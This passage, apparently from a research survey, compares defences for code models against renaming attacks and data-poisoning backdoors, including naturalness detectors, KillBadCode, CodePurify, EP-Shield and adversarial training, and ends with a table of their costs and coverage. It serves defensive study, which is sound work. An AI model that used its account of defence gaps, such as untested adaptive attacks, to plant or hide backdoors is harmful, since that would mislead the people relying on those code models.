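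A detector's false alarms, on the other hand, stay the same while the attacks worth catching become rarer. RoPGen stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks on clone detection. In the earlier example, where one program in 1,000 is an attack, about one in 4,000 would then be an attack that could still mislead the model. The precision of a detector with a 92% detection rate and a 6.07% false alarm rate would drop from 1.5% to 0.4%. At that precision, a detector that only replaces a suspect name could still be worthwhile, but one that refuses programs or sends them to a reviewer would be hard to justify.

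The studies compared here treat naturalness detectors and adversarial training as alternatives, and none puts a detector in front of an adversarially trained model. A test of the combination would need an attacker who knows about both defences, since an attack designed to beat only one would make the pair look stronger than it is.

### Direct and indirect comparisons

Only a few studies compare naturalness detectors with other defences directly. Yefet and colleagues compared the distance detector with adversarial training and with hiding names on code2vec, and Mu, Xu and colleagues compared EP-Shield with adversarial fine-tuning. For poisoned data, KillBadCode did better than ONION, spectral signatures and activation clustering in its developers' test, and CodePurify did better than the same three and OSeqL. KillBadCode and CodePurify have also been compared with each other, but on natural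 backdoors, which involve no poisoned samples. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers' own method performed best.

The comparison between a naturalness detector and voting is indirect. EP-Shield repaired 96% of successful attacks on CodeBERT for vulnerability detection and 99% for clone detection, while ENBECOME's results amount to reductions of 77% and 94%. The two studies used different sets of attacks, and EP-Shield's test probably left out the examples that GPT-4 had failed to repair. ENBECOME also needs no detector to decide which inputs to treat, whereas EP-Shield's figures assume that every attacked snippet reaches the purifier.

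The figures in the table come from separate studies, so they can't be used to rank the defences. "Outputs" means that the defence needs only the victim model's answers or confidence. An adaptive attack is one that responds to the defence.

| Defence | Access to the model | Retraining | Attacks covered | Cost on clean code | Running cost | Guarantee | Adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
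| Whole-snippet perplexity | None | No | Few; long code hides them | Depends on threshold | One language-model run | None | No |
| Distance between names | Name vectors | No | Renaming, dead code | 2 points of F1 | Very low | None | No |
| ONION | None | No | Single odd tokens | 1 to 5 points; far more on repair | One language-model run per token | None | No |
| KillBadCode | None | After cleaning | Repeated triggers | 6.8% of clean samples removed | 5 to 43 minutes per data set | None | Partly |
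| EP-Shield | Outputs, to train the purifier | No | Renaming | 6% to 9% of clean snippets flagged | One or two LLM runs | None | No |
| Spectral signatures | Internal vectors | After cleaning | Some backdoors | Usually under 1 point | An extra training run | None | No |
| Activation clustering | Internal vectors | After cleaning | Some backdoors | Up to 5 points | An extra training run | None | No |
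| OSeqL | Outputs | No | Dead-code triggers | 2 to 8 points | Many model runs | None | No |
| CodePurify | Outputs | No | Triggers in one name or statement | Up to 1.5 points | One model run per name and statement | None | No |
| CodeGarrison | None | No | Attacks that shift the vectors | 4% to 6% of clean snippets flagged | Three small models and a classifier | None | No |
| Adversarial training | Full | Yes | Attacks like those in training | From a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss | Minutes to days of training | None | Yes, on Llama |
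| Hidden or uniform names | None | Yes, to limit the loss | Renaming | 10 points of F1 on code2vec | Very low | Full, for renamed variables | Not needed for renaming |
| Stripping comments and directives | None | No | Text in comments and directives | Up to 8.6% more detections | Very low | Full, for the text removed | Not needed for that text |
| On-the-fly adaptation | Outputs or internal vectors | No | Tested only on ordinary errors | 2- to 13-point gain | 2 to 59 seconds per input | None | No |
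| ENBECOME | Outputs | No | Renaming, some backdoors | From a 0.3-point gain to a 4.3-point loss | 100 model runs | Claimed for about two names; proof doesn't fit the method | No |
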